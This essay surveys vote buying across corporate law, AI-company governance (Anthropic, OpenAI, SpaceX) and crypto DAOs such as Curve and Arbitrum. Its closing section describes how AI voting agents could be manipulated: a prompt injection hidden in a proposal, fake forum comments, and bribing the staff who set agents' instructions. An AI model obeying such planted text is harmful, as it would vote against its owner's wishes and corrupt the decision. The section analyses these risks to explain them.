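Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set much of the law on vote buying. They once treated any sale of a shareholder's vote as illegal, reasoning that shareholders were entitled to one another's independent judgment. Lee's *Empty Voting* traces how this changed.

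In Schreiber v. Carney (1982), the airline Texas International wanted a merger that Jet Capital, a large shareholder, was ready to veto. The airline offered Jet Capital a loan, subject to approval by the disinterested shareholders, and Jet Capital dropped its opposition. The court upheld the arrangement, holding that vote buying is illegal if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders, and that a judge can still review any other vote purchase for fairness.

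Courts later became more lenient toward outside buyers. In a 1999 case involving IXC Communications, an acquirer had paid a large shareholder to support a merger, and the court refused to halt the vote because the other shareholders could still defeat the deal. In a 2002 case over Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Compaq, the court said shareholders could sell their votes "to the highest bidder". It was stricter with managers who buy votes with the company's money.

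In Crown EMAK v. Kurz (2010), Delaware's Supreme Court examined vote purchases by outsiders more closely. Donald Kurz, who was fighting for control of a marketing company, paid $225,000 for 150,000 shares that the seller could not yet transfer. He received the votes at once and was to receive the shares later. The court did not consider this improper vote buying, because Kurz had taken on the economic risk along with the votes. It still threw the votes out because the deal broke the restrictions on transferring the shares. The court's reasoning about economic risk would make a decisive block of fully hedged votes like Perry's vulnerable to challenge.

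An empty voter does not fit the classic definition neatly, since a classic vote buyer pays for the vote alone, while Perry bought whole shares and disposed of the risk. Lee sees no principled difference between the two and argues that the courts' reasoning covers both. The case law has a bigger gap, because it deals with a single buyer or a group acting together. Several hedge funds could each acquire a few percent for their own reasons and together decide the outcome, with no agreement for a court to strike down.

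### What the disclosure rules miss

A court can't act on a purchase that nobody has noticed. In the United States, an investor who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it. The deadline was ten days in Perry's time, and the SEC has since cut it to five business days. *SEC Resolves Empty Voting Action Involving King-Mylan Merger* (Haas, 2009) explains that passive institutions can use a shorter form with a later deadline, which in 2004 was 45 days after the end of the year. Perry relied on this exception, but the SEC ruled that an investor who buys shares mainly to swing a merger vote is not passive.

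Someone who borrows 4% of the votes over a record date stays below the disclosure threshold. An investor with a large economic stake but few formal votes, like Perry in Rubicon, may also stay below it. Britain closed part of this gap in 2005 by requiring investors to disclose economic stakes during takeover bids. Hu and Black also proposed letting companies limit the votes of empty voters and ask large shareholders to attest that a real stake backs their votes. They wanted record dates closer to meetings, which would leave less time for a shareholder's votes and economic stake to diverge.

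The problem may now arise without a scheming hedge fund. Hu and Hamermesh argue in *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments* (2024) that mainstream institutions now often vote with mixed incentives as a by-product of their size and of index investing. In the merger above, an index fund that owned ten acquirer shares and twenty target shares would gain about $42 without hedging if the acquirer paid 0.9.

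This matters in law because Delaware's courts give special weight to approval by disinterested shareholders. Hu and Hamermesh say it is nearly impossible to tell which large institutions qualify, since the public data fall far short of what a court would need. They propose that courts presume an institution is disinterested and let challengers rebut this with public information about its holdings. Their argument shows that the incentives exist, but not that they have changed the outcome of many votes.

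### Anthropic: an election that money cannot win outright

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its filing for the sale, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Share in profits | Can an outsider get the votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One vote per share in general votes | Yes | Yes, by buying or borrowing shares |
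| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes | Usually, because it becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No | Only through the founders |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the board | No | Only through the trustees |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No | Only through the employees |

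According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of that vote. Someone who bought them all would still lose to founders who voted together, and issuing more shares would not change this.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. A buyer with most of the Class A votes cast would then win the general vote. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. In either case, votes borrowed over a record date could matter, although they would decide only three board seats.

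A buyer who wanted the other four seats would have to go through the trust. It has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote, so nobody can become a trustee by buying shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. The trust is an empty voter by Hu and Black's definition, and Anthropic designed it to be one.

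The drawback of this design, in the terms of the previous section, is that a trustee who would lose nothing if the share price fell has no financial loss for a briber to cover. Conscience, legal duty and reputation protect the vote instead. The trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, have considerable reputations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's 2023 account already described a way for large supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust without its consent. An outsider can't buy those votes on the market, but could offer terms that would make founders and employees richer. In Dekel and colleagues' terms, such an offer is a campaign promise, because the voters are paid only if the buyer wins.

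Any of these votes would also affect Claude's behaviour only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management. They choose directors, the directors oversee the managers, and the managers decide what the model refuses.

Suppliers can influence those managers more directly. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, both without general voting rights, according to Zinner's figures from the final prospectus. But Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Its contracts determine when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. Google has yet to provide $10 billion of conditional financing, and the chipmaker AMD up to $2.5 billion. A supplier that wanted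 an earlier release date could ask for it the next time Anthropic needed something.

Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. The share sale also improved Anthropic's bargaining position. The company expects to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds, more than the $70.7 billion that falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026.

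### OpenAI: a charity with a large stake

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, holds the decisive votes at OpenAI. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%, but that only the foundation appoints the board. Someone who bought Microsoft's entire stake would still have no right to choose a director. No one can buy the foundation either, because a charity has no shares.

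OpenAI is still privately held, so investors can't borrow its shares on a stock market over a record date. The company said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public offering, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that it may list in 2027. Public shares would be easy to buy or borrow, but they would give holders little control if the foundation kept its right to appoint the board.

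This leaves the foundation's 11 directors, any six of whom make a majority. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's conduct, counts only two who do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine have to protect a charitable mission as foundation directors and investors' returns as company directors. An agreement with California's attorney general keeps the foundation in control and required it to add one of the two directors who are not on the company's board.

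Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation has a lot of money at stake. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year. A safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about 400 times what it gave away, a loss the directors would notice without being bribed.

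Money can influence a company without votes, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the votes to keep Altman out, but the company would have been left with almost no employees. He was back within five days.

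### SpaceX: one controlling shareholder

SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, has owned xAI and its Grok models since February 2026. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The public bought Class A shares, which investors can trade and lend like any other listed shares.

Anyone who buys or borrows Class A shares in SpaceX is unlikely to win a contested vote with them. According to filings with the Federal Communications Commission from before the merger with xAI and the listing, Musk held about 79% of the votes and about 42% of the equity. Both events changed those figures, but as long as he holds a majority of the votes, nobody can outvote him by buying or borrowing Class A shares. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), so Delaware's vote-buying cases would not bind the courts in a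 dispute.

Musk could make his votes emptier by hedging his shares, as the executives did with collars. He would have a smaller economic stake in the outcome but the same control.

A buyer who wanted Musk's votes would have to compensate him in full, just as a buyer would the lone official in Dal Bó's theory. The compensation could be a contract for rocket launches, which need not look like a bribe. The US government is one of SpaceX's largest customers, and such a contract could be worth more to Musk than a setting in Grok.

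## Open bribes for votes on Curve

On Curve, an exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts, vote buyers openly call their payments bribes and publish the amounts. Votium, the largest market for these votes, opened in September 2021 and was still running in 2026.

Curve specialises in stablecoins, digital coins meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Traders swap one coin for another using pools of coins that other people have deposited. The depositors earn fees and newly issued CRV, Curve's own token. A company that issues a stablecoin wants a large pool so that its customers can sell a lot of the coin without pushing down the price. New CRV attracts depositors, so the company wants its pool to receive as much of it as possible.

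According to Curve's *Gauge Weights*, the exchange issues a fixed amount of CRV each week and splits it among pools in proportion to votes, so a pool with 10% of the votes gets 10% of the CRV. The split changes every Thursday. Voters can change their vote on a given pool every ten days, and unchanged votes carry over to the next week.

Only people who lock up their CRV can vote. *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan, 2023) gives the number of votes as *w* = *a* × *t*/*t*max, where *a* is the number of tokens, *t* is the length of the lock and *t*max is four years. Locking 1,000 CRV for four years gives 1,000 votes, while locking them for a week gives fewer than five. Owners can't sell locked tokens. Michael Egorov, Curve's founder, who designed the system, intended this to make voters live with the long-term results of their choices.

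### One round, from bribe to payment

Many CRV owners don't want to tie up their money for four years. Convex Finance takes their CRV, locks it for the maximum time and gives them a token they can sell. By March 2023, Convex held 45% of all locked CRV. People who lock Convex's own token, CVX, for just 16 weeks decide how Convex votes with that CRV.

A round takes two weeks. A project deposits a bribe on Votium and names the pool it wants to promote. CVX holders then divide their votes among the pools. Convex Finance's *Gauge Weight Voting* explains that Convex adds up the results and votes on Curve in the same proportions. Those who voted for the project's pool share the bribe in proportion to their votes. Holders who don't want to compare offers can delegate their votes to Votium, which picks the best-paying offers, according to Exponential, a crypto investment site. Hidden Hand ran a similar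 market for Balancer, a rival exchange, and kept 4% of the rewards that voters claimed.

In some of these markets, a smart contract checks the votes and pays the voters. Stake DAO's *Votemarket v2 whitepaper* notes that exchanges' voting contracts usually don't store past votes, so voters must claim their money every round or risk losing it. Votium and Hidden Hand instead calculated payments off the blockchain, which is more convenient but requires voters to trust the operator.

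Voters also can't be sure how much they will earn. Someone who votes for a pool expecting $10 may get much less if a larger voter joins later and dilutes the payout, according to a draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal. Hidden Hand let projects offer a fixed amount per vote, which avoids this.

### When a dollar of bribe buys more than a dollar of tokens

A project that wants more deposits can also pay depositors directly. Bribing voters works better only if each dollar of bribes brings depositors more than a dollar of CRV. In a March 2024 example from CVX5, a group that helps projects with these payments, Convex's votes directed about $2.14 million of CRV per round and projects had offered $1.81 million in bribes, so the average dollar of bribes bought $1.18 of CRV.

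Suppose another project joins, and each pool's share of the votes equals its share of the bribes. A bribe of $100,000 is 5.2% of the new total of $1.91 million, so the project's pool receives 5.2% of the CRV, worth about $112,000. Larger bribes bring in more CRV, but less per dollar.

| New bribe | CRV for the pool's depositors | CRV per dollar of bribe | Gain over paying depositors directly |
|---|---|---|---|
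| $100,000 | $112,000 | $1.12 | $12,000 |
| $158,000 | $171,800 | $1.09 | $13,800 |
| $330,000 | $330,000 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $500,000 | $463,200 | $0.93 | −$36,800 |

The best bribe is about $158,000. Beyond that, each extra dollar adds less than a dollar of CRV because it dilutes the project's earlier dollars. CVX5 estimated that depositors at the time wanted a return of at least 10% a year. At that rate, and ignoring trading fees, $112,000 of CRV every two weeks would support about $29 million of deposits, compared with $26 million if the project paid its $100,000 directly to depositors.

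Competition shrinks this advantage. If *n* projects value the CRV equally and each chooses its most profitable bribe, together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the CRV's value. With two projects, a dollar of bribes buys $2 of CRV, and with ten it buys $1.11. The bribes in CVX5's example came to 85% of the CRV's value, about what six or seven equal competitors would spend. According to CVX5, many projects wait to make their offers until just before the deadline, when they can see what the others have offered.

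The remaining gap partly compensates projects for risk. They pay the bribe before depositors receive the CRV, and if CRV's price fell by more than 11% in the meantime, the project that bid $100,000 would have done better to pay depositors directly. The gap narrowed on Balancer. In *Optimize AURA/ETH and AuraBAL Stable Incentives to Maximize Protocol Benefit*, 0xShunbun, Lamentations and 0xahtle proposed that Aura, Balancer's equivalent of Convex, stop relying on Hidden Hand alone because bribes there had become less efficient, and Aura's members agreed.

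Voters on Curve get a much better price than the 101-member board that sold its vote for $101, because each Curve vote always redirects a little CRV, whatever everyone else does. Buyers bid for votes until the price is close to the value of that CRV.

### What Frax paid for its votes

Lloyd and colleagues found that projects had paid $248 million in bribes through Votium by March 2023. Frax Finance, which issues a stablecoin, was the largest buyer. It also locked CRV directly and held CVX, so its costs for all three ways of getting votes can be compared up to February 2023.

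| Route | Amount committed | Votes obtained | Reported cost per vote | Longest lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking CRV on Curve | $618,830 | 17.3 million | 5.1 cents | Four years |
| Locking CVX on Convex | $64.74 million | 2.88 billion | 2.2 cents | 16 weeks |
| Bribes through Votium | $103.69 million | 6.72 billion (estimated) | 1.5 cents | None |

The first row contains a discrepancy, because $618,830 divided by 17.3 million votes is 3.6 cents per vote. Bribes are the cheapest route with either figure. This is surprising, since one would expect buyers to pay extra for votes that don't require them to lock up money.

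The comparison makes bribes look better than they are, though, because Frax had been locking CRV for only about seven months and could keep voting with the locked tokens in later rounds at no extra cost. Even at 5.1 cents, locking would match the price of bribes once Frax had cast about three and a half times as many votes with the tokens. Frax could also sell the tokens when the lock ended, whereas money spent on bribes can't be recovered. But anyone who locks tokens bears the loss if their price falls. Frax's CRV fell from about 89 cents a token when it was locked to about 70 cents in March 2024. A project that only pays bribes avoids this risk, so it can influence Curve without the long-term stake that Egorov's system requires.

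After the first eight rounds, the correlation between a pool's share of the bribes and its share of the votes was 0.99. Out of 691 results, only one pool got less than 80% of the votes that its share of the bribes would predict. This would be expected if most voters want the most money. If one pool paid more per vote than the others, voters would switch to it until the rates evened out, and each pool would then have the same share of the votes as of the bribes.

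Lloyd and colleagues caution that the correlation doesn't prove bribes caused the votes. Some voters may have their own deposits in a pool, and some projects may pay for votes they would have received anyway. Both are plausible, but neither explains why the shares match so closely across hundreds of results.

### Do the bribes find the best pools?

Defenders of the system argue that bribes show what each pool is worth, since a project that expects little from a larger pool won't pay much for one. They also say that holders deserve to be paid for their attention. For its fifth anniversary in August 2025, Curve credited paid votes with giving holders a steady income and showing that community governance can work on a large scale.

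The trouble with the first argument is that a bribe shows what a pool is worth to the project paying for it, not to Curve. Curve would gain most from pools that bring in many traders and high fees, but these may belong to projects with little money. Colebrander and Nave conclude in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that Hidden Hand favoured projects with deeper treasuries. Some projects can also pay in tokens they issue themselves, which makes their bribes a poor measure of what they are willing to give up.

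The argument about attention has some support. Holders of 95% of locked CVX voted on how to divide the CRV, an unusually high turnout for a DAO. But the bribes seem to buy participation without much scrutiny, since a holder who delegates to Votium doesn't have to know anything about the pools. Participation also falls sharply when nobody is paying. About 2,555 addresses voted directly on Curve's division of CRV, compared with an average of 24 on questions such as which new pools should be eligible for it.

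Balancer's members had this argument in 2026, and the critics won. In *BAL Tokenomics Revamp*, danielmk, 0xDanko and colleagues said that a few large holders and Aura had captured the voting, and that Balancer was paying intermediaries to attract deposits that earned less in fees than they cost. Balancer collected about $1.65 million a year in fees but kept only $290,000 for its treasury. The rest went to token lockers, partners and bribes, some of which Balancer itself funded. It also issued new tokens worth about $580,000 a year, so it was giving away more than it earned. However, these figures come from the months after an exploit had driven away many depositors.

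A developer who had built five pools on Balancer accepted most of this diagnosis but opposed ending the votes. Without outside investors or grants, the developer had bought voting tokens and used them to direct rewards to the new pools. Ending the votes, the developer argued, would leave small builders with no way to attract deposits without asking for permission. "The circular economics deserve to die," the developer wrote. "The discovery mechanism does not." This is the best argument for a vote market, because a committee that hands out rewards may never notice an unknown builder. The argument would be stronger if the pools had already shown they could keep their depositors after the rewards stopped.

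### Fewer exchanges, but still a market

*SDGP-68*, a notice from Stake DAO, confirms that Balancer adopted the plan. Balancer stopped issuing tokens and ended its votes on how to distribute them. According to Balancer's *Voting Incentive Marketplaces*, Hidden Hand had already closed in December 2025, after handling more than $35 million in bribes.

Other exchanges have abandoned vote-locking. The Defiant's *Pendle Sparks Debate With veTokenomics Phase Out Plan* reports that Pendle, which held over $3.5 billion in deposits, replaced its votes with an algorithm that it expected to cut new issuance by about 30%. PancakeSwap also dropped the model, and ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, calls its experience a textbook case of bribes misdirecting rewards. Egorov objected to both changes and still considers vote-locking one of the best ways to align people's interests over time, though as Curve's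 founder he has a stake in the question.

Curve has kept the system. A notice for Convex's vote of 26 February 2026, reproduced by Alea Research, directed voters to Votium for possible payments. But projects now compete for less CRV. Curve's *CRV Emission Rate Gets a Cut* (2025) shows that annual issuance fell from about 275 million CRV in the first year to 115.5 million in the year from August 2025. Issuance is scheduled to fall by about 16% every August, which implies roughly 97 million CRV for the following year. Unless the price of CRV rises, the most a sensible project would pay in bribes will fall as issuance does.

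### Why a bad round does limited damage

Paying for votes on Curve is less dangerous than most vote buying because the votes only divide a fixed budget. In CVX5's example, a project that spent $100,000 on a useless pool would divert about $112,000 of CRV. Someone who bought every Convex vote could direct only $2.14 million in that round and would have to pay again to keep control in the next. Other voters can move their votes within days, but they can't recover CRV already paid to depositors. Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services, also uses stakes to direct newly issued tokens.

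These limits depend on what is being voted on, and the same voters also decide questions where the limits don't apply. Colebrander and Nave note that Hidden Hand could have extended its market to general proposals with little extra work. In 2022, Frax and another project, Olympus, openly offered bribes to influence a one-off decision. A hacker had taken $80 million from lending pools run by Tribe DAO, whose members first voted to compensate the victims and then narrowly reversed the decision. Frax and Olympus, which had lost about $21 million between them, offered holders roughly 10 cents per token, or more than $9 million in total, to support full compensation. Tribe DAO approved it that September. Many people thought the victims deserved the money, but no later vote could recover it once Tribe DAO had paid them.

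Some decisions about an AI system could work like Curve's budget. Voters could divide a training budget among several sources of data each month, and a bad choice would affect only that month's spending, although removing its effects from the model might require retraining. A refusal policy is harder to divide into shares, but a later vote can restore the old one. If a bought vote releases a model's weights, no later vote can take back the copies outsiders have made.

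## Rented votes in the Arbitrum elections

LobbyFi, a marketplace that was selling votes by late 2024, rents out votes on one-off decisions, including who sits on the bodies that supervise a DAO, whereas a vote bought on Curve redirects a little money for a week or two. LobbyFi has been most active in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain at lower cost. Arbitrum's governance token is ARB.

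### A delegate whose votes are for sale

LobbyFi acts as a delegate. ARB holders assign it their votes, keep their tokens and can withdraw at any time. It then sells the whole bloc of votes separately for each proposal. According to Colebrander and Nave, a buyer can pay a fixed price in Ether (ETH) and decide at once how the bloc votes. Otherwise, bidders put money on the ballot options, and the bloc votes for the option that attracts the most money, provided the bids reach a reserve of 10% of the fixed price. If they don't, LobbyFi abstains. Abstentions count towards Arbitrum's quorum, so even an unsold bloc can help a proposal pass.

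The LobbyFi team sets the prices. It generally asks for 1% of the expected financial gain when a proposal has a clear beneficiary. Otherwise it tries to charge less than it would cost to get votes by other means, such as borrowing tokens. The team can also refuse to sell the bloc's votes on a proposal it considers harmful and vote against the proposal instead, which protects the DAO only as long as the team's judgment is good.

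The 1% rule bases the price on what the buyer gains, without accounting for what everyone else might lose. An applicant for a $500,000 grant would pay $5,000, which is a good deal if the votes raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point. The fixed prices varied widely in early 2025, according to Colebrander and Nave's figures.

| What the DAO was deciding | Fixed price | LobbyFi's share of the votes | Price per 1,000 votes |
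|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to adopt Timeboost, a way of selling priority for transactions | 18.85 ETH | 8.3% | $1.88 |
| Whether to create OpCo, a body to carry out the DAO's strategy | 7.5 ETH | 12.8% | $0.97 |
| Whether to put more treasury money into stable assets | 2.5 ETH | 14.5% | $0.33 |
| Whether to fund a programme of security audits | 0.45 ETH | 11.6% | $0.05 |

These were asking prices, and nobody paid most of them. The fixed prices for the first quarter of 2025 added up to about 81 ETH, but instant sales brought in only 5.2 ETH. That gave the token holders a return of about 0.2% for the quarter. Of the 122 wallets that had delegated to LobbyFi, one supplied more than 92% of the tokens. That wallet's arrival raised LobbyFi's share of the votes from about 1% to 10%, and its departure would have reversed the increase.

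LobbyFi had fewer votes on Optimism, a similar network, and asked just 0.01 ETH there for the right to decide how its bloc voted on a software upgrade.

### The committee election of April 2025

From 27 March to 3 April 2025, the DAO held an election for the first three members of OpCo's Oversight and Transparency Committee. The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the DAO, had vetted the 12 candidates. LobbyFi reasoned in its notice for the election, *OpCo*, that this vetting made it safe to sell votes. It valued a seat at about 66 ETH, based on $7,500 a month for a year and a possible bonus of 100,000 ARB. The whole bloc of votes would go to one candidate, for a fixed price of 5 ETH or an auction bid of at least 0.5 ETH. The fixed price was 7.6% of the seat's value, well above the 1% rule, which would have given a price of 0.66 ETH.

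A user called hitmonlee.eth paid the 5 ETH, about $10,000, to back Joseph Schiarizzi. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, this bought the votes of 19.3 million ARB, worth about $6.5 million. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

The buyer paid rent of 0.15% of the tokens' value, or about a twentieth of a cent per vote. Perry paid 22 cents per Mylan vote, or 1.2% of the share price, which is nearly eight times the Arbitrum rate. If a bad decision had lowered the price of ARB by more than 0.15%, the token holders would have lost more than the buyer paid. A small holder can reasonably ignore this risk, because a few thousand votes almost never decide anything. The owner of the largest wallet had less reason to ignore it, because that wallet supplied most of a bloc with nearly a tenth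 of the votes.

Schiarizzi lost the election, although CryptoSlate wrote as if he would earn the salary. The tally in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* puts him fourth with 26.3 million votes, 14.4 million behind the last winner. Without the 19.3 million rented votes, he would have had about 7 million and finished sixth. The rented votes could not have elected any of the other losing candidates either. The strongest of them, Pedro Breuer, had 12.3 million votes and would still have been about 9 million short with the rented votes added. If there had been five seats instead of three, however, the rented votes would have put Schiarizzi on the committee in place of Marc Zeller.

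Elections with many candidates are easier to swing than yes-or-no votes. Colebrander and Nave point out that, to change the result, a rented bloc must be larger than the gap between the lowest-placed winner and the highest-placed loser in an election, or between yes and no on a proposal. More than 80% of voters usually agree on Arbitrum's proposals. If other delegates cast 170 million votes and split 80 to 20, the gap is 102 million, over five times LobbyFi's bloc.

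### Why Arbitrum did not ban the market

The Arbitrum Foundation waited until after the election to open a debate, to avoid influencing the result, according to Shittu in *Lobby Finance Vote-Buying on Arbitrum Raises Alarms Over DAO Security*. It said that it would not impose a ban on its own, and that its vetting could exclude people with legal problems or conflicts of interest but could not identify who would do the job best.

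Most of the delegates who replied opposed a ban. JoJo, a prominent delegate, argued in *DAO Discussion* that people will always rent out tokens that carry power, as they already did on Curve. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a rule, because somebody would have to trace each purchase, judge the buyer's motives and check for hidden ties to a candidate. A buyer might back the weakest candidate to sabotage the committee.

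Others in the same *DAO Discussion* thread feared that a ban would push vote sales into private deals. Lampros DAO's delegates said that LobbyFi's openness had let the community see who bought the votes and for whom. This gives LobbyFi a little too much credit, because Schiarizzi, not LobbyFi, disclosed that the buyer claimed to have backed him. Still, a private deal might have left no trace.

The delegate WinVerse proposed a cap on the votes that a bloc could give one candidate, with any excess going to its other choices. A cap of 10 million would have left Schiarizzi with about 17 million votes. But LobbyFi could evade the cap by splitting its tokens among several addresses, unless the DAO could prove that the addresses were linked.

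The most popular remedy was to outcompete LobbyFi by paying people to stake their ARB or delegate it to active members. This could work because LobbyFi's actual return was low, but it could also create a few powerful delegates who would be easier to bribe. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) finds that delegation tends to concentrate votes in a few wallets. In 81.3% of the DAOs the paper covers, the ten largest token holders already have more than half of the voting power.

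The DAO loosened its rules on candidates voting for themselves in mid-2025. Under its Responsible Voting Policy, a candidate in a three-seat election could give themselves no more than a third of their own votes, and no more than they gave any other candidate. *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO’s Procedures*, by Entropy, which advises the DAO, argued that vote buying had made this impossible to enforce. A candidate could send money to a new address and buy votes from there, putting rivals who obeyed the policy at a disadvantage. Entropy proposed scrapping the policy and asking candidates to disclose when they vote for themselves. The DAO agreed, but kept shielded voting, which hides ballots until an election closes.

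The change was still visible a year later, when the committee held another election. Holzwarth (2026) disclosed in *Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)* that he had given half of his votes to himself and half to JoJo. When a candidate votes for himself, the public at least knows who benefits.

### A stress test on the Security Council

Arbitrum's Security Council is a more valuable target than the committee. Any nine of its 12 members can sign to change the network's software in an emergency or veto the DAO's decisions. The DAO elects half of the council every six months. The Defiant's *Arbitrum DAO Elects Six New Security Council Members Amid Ongoing Kelp Fallout* reports that in 2026 the council froze more than 30,000 ETH connected with an attack on Kelp, another crypto project.

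blockful, a company that studies attacks on DAOs, stood for the council in autumn 2025 and bought votes for itself through LobbyFi. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, it announced the purchase and promised to resign if elected. The votes cost 1.4 ETH, a few thousand dollars. blockful said that the best outcome would be for the other delegates to keep it off the council, and they did. According to Entropy, delegates who had held back some of their votes used them to push blockful out of the top six.

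Some delegates welcomed the test, and one wanted blockful to keep the seat if it won. A contributor to the council's software, dzack23, objected that even if blockful resigned promptly, the council might have to work with 11 members, or give blockful a key for several weeks while the DAO arranged a replacement. Entropy complained that blockful had created the emergency it now wanted to investigate, and that rewarding this would encourage others. blockful replied that it had already warned the foundation and applied to the DAO for a grant, without success.

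The test is weak evidence that the DAO can defend itself, because blockful told everyone what it had done. A real attacker would keep quiet and leave the other delegates less time to respond. Votes in this election also lost weight after the first week, which discourages late purchases but weakens late defences. On the other hand, LobbyFi was selling to a well-known company and might have refused an unknown buyer who seemed suspicious.

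blockful later estimated that a guaranteed seat would take around 30 million ARB, worth about $8.5 million at the time. At the rate paid in the committee election, renting that many votes would cost only about $13,000, although LobbyFi's bloc in April had been just two thirds of that size. One seat does not give control of the council, but four hostile members could block an emergency upgrade by refusing to sign.

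By the end of 2025, Arbitrum Gaming Ventures (AGV), a part of the DAO that invests in games for the network, had adopted a more precise rule for electing its 2026 council. Before the election, AGV proposed that the DAO hold a yes-or-no vote in December on any winner who would have lost without votes from a vote-buying platform. If the DAO rejected the winner, the next eligible candidate would take the seat. The organisers repeated the policy to voters when the election opened.

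This rule has two advantages over a ban. It applies no matter who paid, so nobody has to investigate the buyer's motives. A saboteur also cannot unseat a popular candidate by buying votes for them, because a candidate who would have won anyway keeps the seat. LobbyFi could sell its votes in the second ballot too, but a single bloc has less influence over a yes-or-no question. The rule's main weakness is that it can catch only purchases the organisers know about.

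The DAO never banned LobbyFi, but it is unclear whether the marketplace is still selling votes in late 2026. Its most recent known sale was to blockful. blockful ran again in 2026, and a delegate wrote in *March 2026 Security Council Election* (2026) that its earlier purchase of votes should not disqualify it.

Conditions for vote buyers have, if anything, improved. BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026) reports that the leading candidate won with 25.2 million weighted votes, only about 30% more than LobbyFi had in April 2025. Blockworks, the DAO's second-largest delegate, has since said it is winding down that role. Unless its supporters choose another active delegate, each rented vote will count for more.

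### When AI agents cast the votes

The DAO had also tried giving votes away, agreeing in September 2024 to delegate 7 million ARB from its treasury for a year to Event Horizon, a project meant to give influence to capable people who could not afford many tokens. Event Horizon issued about 200 voting passes. Each pass carries one vote, and a majority of participating holders decides how the entire pool votes.

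Low turnout therefore gives each participant a lot of power. If 20 pass holders vote, 11 of them control all 7 million votes, or about 636,000 each. A buyer who paid those 11 holders $100 each would spend $1,100. The same number of votes would have cost about $3,600 at the rate paid for LobbyFi's bloc in April 2025.

Event Horizon then turned the passes into AI agents. An agent can explain a proposal to its owner, suggest a vote that fits the owner's preferences, or vote by itself within limits the owner sets. In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group and delegate, objected that the DAO had never approved this change and that the project had not yet brought in the promised new voters. It asked the DAO to choose between keeping the 7 million ARB in the pool, cutting it to 100,000, and ending the project. L2BEAT liked the idea of AI voters but wanted the experiment to continue with too little voting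 power to swing a decision.

Areta, another delegate, voted for the cut to 100,000. It opposed ending the project because the DAO was already struggling to reach quorum. LobbyFi put its bloc up for sale in this vote for 2.5 ETH, so someone could have rented human votes to decide how much power the AI voters would keep.

Few AI agents vote in DAOs so far. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and found ten that described agents as taking part in governance. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an agent on past proposals and found that its choices matched the DAOs' decisions about 93% of the time. If most proposals pass easily, an agent that always voted yes would also score well. The figure is little evidence of how an agent would handle a close vote that someone was trying to buy.

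A buyer could still pay the agent's owner to change its settings, just as they could pay any other voter, but they could also bribe the people who run the service. Those people (a team of four at Event Horizon) choose the underlying model and write its standing instructions, so one bribed employee might change hundreds of votes at once.

Buyers can also target the text that an agent reads. Balietti and colleagues warn that outsiders can manipulate an agent even when it faithfully represents its owner. In a prompt injection, someone plants text that the AI system mistakes for an instruction. For example, a supplement seller could hide a sentence in a proposal telling any AI reader that its owner supports looser rules on medical advice. If all the agents run on the same model, a sentence that works on one will probably work on most of them, and the buyer pays nothing per vote. The seller could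 also post dozens of fake comments in the forum so that the agents conclude the proposal is popular. Unlike a private bribe, these attacks leave public evidence, but people may not look for it until after the vote.

Agents could make ordinary bribery easier too. Few people would read an offer of ten cents for a vote, but an agent told to earn its owner money could compare thousands of such offers.

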